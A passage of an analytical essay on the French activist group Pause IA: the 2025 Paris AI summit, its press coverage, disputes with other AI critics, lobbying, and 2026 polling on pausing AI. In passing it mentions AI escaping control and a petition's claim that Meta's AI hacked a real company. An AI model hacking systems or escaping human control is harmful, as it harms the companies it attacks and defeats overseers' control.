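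Other critics had different reasons for calling the summit a failure. Müller and Spielkamp (2025) wrote in *AI Action Summit in Paris* that France had missed the chance to challenge the "bigger-is-better" outlook of the large technology companies. Writing for AlgorithmWatch, which studies the social effects of automated systems, they complained about energy, water, precarious work and concentrated power. Like Pause IA, they would have welcomed fewer giant general-purpose models, but a summit devoted to extinction risk would probably have disappointed them too.

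### Whether the protests changed anything

The result closest to the campaign's demands was Inesia, a new French institute for evaluating AI and its security. The government created it shortly before the summit by pooling the work of existing bodies, including Inria, the national computing research institute. Chappaz said that these bodies could assess how secure and transparent models were and whether they complied with the EU's AI Act. They would also exchange good practice with safety institutes abroad, much as PauseAI's third demand required. When the deputy Christelle D'Intorni asked what resources Inesia would have and whether it would be more than a small observatory, Chappaz named no budget and presented the lack of a new structure as a saving.

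This decision came before the protests, so they cannot explain it. PauseAI itself lists France among the first members of an international network of AI safety institutes that met in San Francisco in November 2024, and France could hardly have stayed in it without an institute of its own. The AI Commission had also recommended this kind of work.

The protesters could not have changed the summit's agenda either. Bouverot told the deputies that the organisers had chosen the titles of the round tables well before the last two weeks of January. DFRLab's *At the AI Action Summit, bragging rights for hosts* (2025) says that people outside government had limited opportunities even during the event, and that direct engagement would have been more constructive. The petition was circulating before the summit opened, so an official may have seen it, but the declaration reflects none of its demands.

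PauseAI has previously suggested that its protests influence governments, noting that Britain announced the Bletchley summit five weeks after the movement's first demonstration. Such timing proves little. The only similar coincidence the campaigners could cite in February 2025 was Britain's refusal to sign the summit declaration two days after the protest in Parliament Square. Campos and Touzet hoped the refusal meant Britain would defend the legacy of Bletchley. Three days after the summit, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

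## Press, allies and legislators

Pause IA needs people who can reach voters and ministers. Between 2024 and 2026 it looked for them among journalists, other critics of AI and members of parliament.

### In the press

Fournes says serious media have invited the movement, but he doesn't name them. No transcript of a debate on French national radio or television has surfaced. The two best-documented interviews were on a business podcast and in an anti-capitalist quarterly.

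In *AI: Existential threat or opportunity?*, an episode of the consultancy Delaware's podcast, Fournes compared the danger of AI to the atomic bomb and discussed hacking, the manipulation of information and the possibility of an AI escaping control. The producers warned listeners of "an unexpected turn", because they usually talked about AI's "infinite potential", and presented Fournes as someone who had left the top of the industry to raise the alarm. This story helps Pause IA answer the suspicion that its members don't understand the technology, although a career in deep learning doesn't make someone good at forecasting.

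The Gresea interview is much fuller, at nine pages. It probably took place in early December 2025, because Fournes says that Anthropic had revealed the Chinese cyberattack using its Claude model three weeks earlier. The editors called his thesis "radical" and put a computer-generated picture of the apocalypse opposite the title page. In the headline, they described him as neither anti-tech nor techno-optimist. In their editorial, they declined to choose between him and their two other guests: Hugues Bersini, a Brussels professor who wants AI to serve the common good, and Le Mouton numérique, a French collective that criticises technology from the left.

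Fournes adapted his case to readers who distrust large companies. He said that a handful of firms driven by profit and competition were deciding whether to create machines more intelligent than people. He argued that a pause would let societies make that choice through citizens' conventions, consultations and parliamentary debates. He also accused technology lobbyists of trying to shift responsibility for harm from developers to users.

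The interviewer asked why he did not campaign for open-source models, public ownership of infrastructure or workers' control instead. Fournes agreed that people should have democratic control over how AI is deployed, and wanted older systems, such as those that recommend videos or score people, to be public and open to audit. But he opposed releasing very powerful models, which he compared to publishing the plans of a nuclear bomb. He did not respond on public ownership, although he could have made the good point that a state laboratory could lose control of its model just as a private one could.

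### The dispute with other critics

Many of those readers would have felt closer to Hiatus, a coalition of French associations and unions that formed for the Paris summit. Signatories of its founding manifesto, *L'IA contre les droits humains, sociaux et environnementaux*, include the Human Rights League, the digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net, Attac, the Solidaires union and the magistrates' union. They object that AI exploits workers in poor countries, deskills jobs, worsens discrimination, accompanies austerity and consumes ever more minerals, water and energy. They demand democratic control and drastic limits on its use. They do not mention extinction, and Pause IA is not among the 22 organisations whose representatives are listed at the end.

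Pause IA and Hiatus would restrict different things. Hiatus mainly opposes how employers and public administrations use AI now, and almost all of those uses would stay legal during a pause. Strict limits on AI in French public services would not prevent a laboratory in California from training a more powerful model. Both campaigns have an interest in slowing the construction of giant data centres.

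Le Mouton numérique, whose president signed the manifesto, told Gresea about its fight against the algorithm that helps France's family benefits office decide which claimants to investigate. Its members said the case had made the dangers of AI far more tangible than the remote dystopias of science fiction. They argue that existing relations of domination, rather than AI itself, are responsible for surveillance and the displacement of workers, and that AI reinforces those relations. They fear that even if a court victory removed the algorithm, officials could carry on with equally unfair investigations. This view is hard to reconcile with Pause IA's central claim that an AI could act against everyone's interests, including those of its owners.

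Some critics say that talk of extinction serves AI companies, because it makes AI look unstoppable and its makers look like responsible guardians. Fournes replied that independent researchers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom had developed the extinction argument. He said OpenAI and Anthropic had largely stopped discussing it in public about eighteen months earlier because it was bad for their image. He added that many safety researchers could earn millions at these companies but choose modest salaries at non-profits.

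He is right about the history, but the people who profit from an idea may not be the ones who invented it. Many safety researchers work for the companies. Fournes was wrong to say that OpenAI had told the US Congress AI posed no risk. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that his worst fear was causing significant harm to the world. Bersini gave a better answer in the same issue. He shares Bengio and Hinton's alarm and considers loss of control the real danger, but he also believes the technology giants exploit the two scientists' warnings.

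Another common charge is that warning about extinction distracts from present harms. Fournes answered that too few people are aware of AI's risks. He added that the length of the tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every four to seven months, so anyone who concentrated on present risks would always be late. But the interviewer had asked about hidden labour, environmental costs and surveillance, and Fournes gave deepfakes and cybersecurity as his examples of current problems, which left the objection that most concerns Hiatus largely unanswered.

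The counter-report is better evidence that Pause IA takes present harms seriously, since it also covers jobs, recommendation algorithms and the environment. It was supported by Technologos, an association critical of technology that draws on the French thinker Jacques Ellul. Ellul held that technology develops by its own logic. Le Mouton numérique rejects this view because it would rule out democratic control. People who already believed that technology escapes its makers' control probably found it easier to accept that AI might do so.

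The two sides were still campaigning separately in late 2026. L'Agenda Militant Indépendant's *Penser Demain #3. Résister à l’IA-bsurde* announced an evening against AI in Paris on 5 November, with round tables on extraction, exploitation and "technofascism". The hosts were the Soulèvements de la Terre, an environmental movement that defends sabotage as a tactic. Pause IA could hardly have joined them, because it bans members for joking about sabotage.

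### Access to legislators

Fournes implied to Gresea that by the end of 2025 the French Senate had received his movement and members of the European Parliament had talked with it. He gave no names or dates, and no minutes of a French hearing with Pause IA have surfaced. The claim is plausible, since a private meeting with a senator would leave no minutes, but it is not evidence of influence.

French parliamentarians did hear about loss of control from other people, including established scientists. When OPECST questioned the AI Commission's co-chairs in March 2024, nobody mentioned extinction. On 2 April 2026, OPECST held a public hearing, recorded in its *Où va l'IA ?* (2026). Raja Chatila, an emeritus professor on the office's scientific council, asked whether human control would always be possible and told members that a coming presentation on AI safety was very important. Jean-Frédéric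 Gerbeau, of the computing research institute Inria, listed loss of control among the questions raised by AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. The deputy Alexandre Sabatou recalled that LeCun had expected progress to slow while Bengio thought AGI could arrive very soon.

Fournes had more visible access in Brussels after he became head of PauseAI in December 2025. He and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, addressed members of the European Parliament and warned of existential risks from the race to build superintelligent AI. PauseAI announced the result as "EU Parliamentarians Acknowledge the Risk of AI". The number of members present and the exact date are unconfirmed, but the address probably took place in December 2025 or later, because PauseAI describes Fournes as its CEO. Acknowledging a risk commits politicians to very little,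 and France did so at Bletchley before resisting binding rules the same month.

PauseAI also called a demonstration outside the European Parliament for 23 February 2026, to ask the EU to start negotiating a global treaty to pause frontier AI. No attendance figure has been found. The Parliament could not grant this demand, because the EU's member governments must authorise treaty negotiations. Activists returned on 21 September, according to Levy (2026), in *IA avancée : 62,3 % des Français voient un risque existentiel*. That day, PauseAI's Belgian coordinator, Didier Coeurnelle, cited an estimate attributed to Anthropic that put the risk of extinction above 10 per cent.

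### The pause becomes a mainstream subject

By September 2026, the idea of a pause had support beyond activists. On 5 June, franceinfo's *Anthropic, l'un des fleurons de l'intelligence artificielle, suggère à ses rivaux* (2026) reported that Anthropic wanted a worldwide coordination system that would let developers agree to slow down or suspend their work without fearing that a rival would overtake them. Pause IA, by contrast, wants governments to impose the halt.

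At the end of July, more than 1,200 employees of large American laboratories asked for international coordination and a slowdown, Levy reports. On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, saying that AI development was out of control. Around the middle of the month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, renewed the call for a slowdown, with support from Altman and Elon Musk. Von der Leyen backed slower development in her annual speech to the European Parliament. Nineteen months earlier, in Paris, she had announced €200 billion for AI.

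In the French-language media, the headline of Euronews' *Les géants de l'IA appellent à freiner par crainte d'une dérive* (2026) presented the industry's leaders as the ones asking for restraint. In Atlantico's *10% de chances d’être tous éliminés de la surface de la planète* (2026), five commentators, not including Fournes, discussed the credibility of the 10 per cent estimate.

WeMove Europe also took up the demand in August. Its petition, *L'IA doit être à notre service* (2026), called on the EU to lead efforts to suspend the development of dangerous systems until companies had proved to independent evaluators that the systems were safe. It cited AI developers' own calls for a slowdown and an incident in which Meta's AI had hacked a real company. The petition also asked for stronger data protection and attacked technology billionaires. Hiatus had made similar social criticisms without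 calling for a pause.

Noyon's essay of 15 September describes how the month's events affected the writer's scepticism. Noyon still suspected that Amodei's increasingly urgent statements reflected nerves before stock-market flotations, but wondered whether amusement at American developers who believe they are building a god might be a professional blind spot. The essay draws a comparison with geologists, many of whom were slow to accept climate change, partly because their training had taught them to think in long cycles and immense natural forces.

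Noyon's remaining objection is that people who warn of extinction predict a takeover by a superintelligence, but the scenarios they offer mostly involve people using AI to worsen existing threats, such as cyberattacks and bioterrorism. This is more precise than the usual complaint that they never explain how extinction would happen. Fournes is open to this criticism, since he often cites the Chinese cyberattack, in which people gave the orders. His argument that people will gradually delegate their decisions to AI does connect such misuse to a takeover, but a cyberattack is no evidence for that argument.

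Noyon looked for an explanation of how a slowdown might work in a plan from the AI Futures Project, a group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In its scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, disclose their computing capacity and stop training new models, while inspectors check that data centres only run existing ones. Each country later builds new data centres within range of the other's missiles, so that if one cheats, the other can destroy its centres. Noyon found the missile arrangement the funniest part, and also mocked the American president's sudden conversion. Pause IA's own plan could be mocked in a similar way, because it too needs Washington and Beijing to agree.

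### What French people told pollsters

In the spring of 2026, CeSIA, which campaigns for AI safety, published a survey it had commissioned from OpinionWay. According to its announcement, *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l’IA*, 8 per cent of respondents wanted to accelerate AI development in France and Europe, 42 per cent wanted to slow it strongly or pause it temporarily, and 75 per cent feared losing control of some AI systems. The announcement omits the sample size and the full wording of the questions. The 42 per cent combines two positions, so the share who wanted a pause could be much smaller.

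A second survey is better documented. The polling firm Public First carried it out for Politico in six Western countries, as Loupia (2026), in *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l’humanité*, reported. It questioned 2,094 French adults online from 13 to 15 September. Levy gives these results for France:

| Subject | Answers |
|---|---|
| The most advanced models | 48.3% would suspend development; 33.4% would continue it for the benefits |
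| France falling behind for the sake of safer AI | 42.6% would accept it; 40.2% would refuse |
| Risk that advanced AI destroys humanity | 26.6% moderate; 23.5% high; 12.2% almost certain; 6.3% none |
| Warnings from inside the laboratories | 49.2% think them sincere; 25.4% see a marketing ploy |

Support for a pause crossed party lines, at 55.8 per cent among voters for the left-wing alliance, 50.6 per cent among those for Macron's bloc and 48.4 per cent among those for the far-right Rassemblement National. But opinion split almost evenly when the question mentioned a national cost, which was Aghion's strongest argument before parliament. The headline figure of 62.3 per cent who saw a risk of destruction includes everyone who called the risk moderate, while 35.7 per cent considered it high or almost certain.

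Neil Chilson, who works on AI policy at the American Abundance Institute, saw an ordinary technological panic that would fade as people gained experience with AI. The youngest respondents do not fit this explanation, since only 4.8 per cent of people aged 18 to 24 never used AI, yet 55.3 per cent wanted a pause, more than in any other age group. An earlier survey, in Boursorama's *L'IA est utilisée par deux Français sur trois* (2026), also found that most French people considered AI a threat even though two in three used it.

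### Whether Pause IA caused the shift

Public First asked its questions within a week of Coxon's resignation, while the heads of the largest AI companies were calling for a slowdown. The answers may reflect that week's news as much as settled opinion. By 15 October, Puel (2026), in *L'IA a gagné les marchés*, was citing another survey as evidence that AI was losing public support worldwide. Pause IA, a French association with about a hundred paying members, cannot be credited with that global trend or with the American announcements behind the September coverage.

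Pause IA had argued for a halt well before these announcements, and it was ready when journalists and the public became interested. It probably sustained French activists' interest in the idea and gave them a group to join. But no comparable French survey exists from before its campaigns, and about 53 per cent of respondents in Britain and Canada were willing to fall behind for the sake of safety, a higher share than in France. On this evidence, Pause IA is much more likely to have benefited from the shift than to have caused it.

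Pause IA called a march in Paris for 14 November. L'Agenda Militant Indépendant's *Grande marche à Paris pour un traité sur l'IA* linked the date to Donald Trump's trip to China four days later, when he was due to meet Xi Jinping. The organisers, including Stop The AI Race, planned marches the same day in San Francisco, New York and Washington. No turnout figure for Paris has surfaced.

The new attention also weakened one of Fournes's defences. In December 2025 he could answer the accusation that he was serving the AI companies by pointing out that they had stopped talking about extinction. Nine months later their chief executives were calling for a slowdown, and 34.2 per cent of French people aged 25 to 34 thought the warnings from inside the laboratories were marketing.
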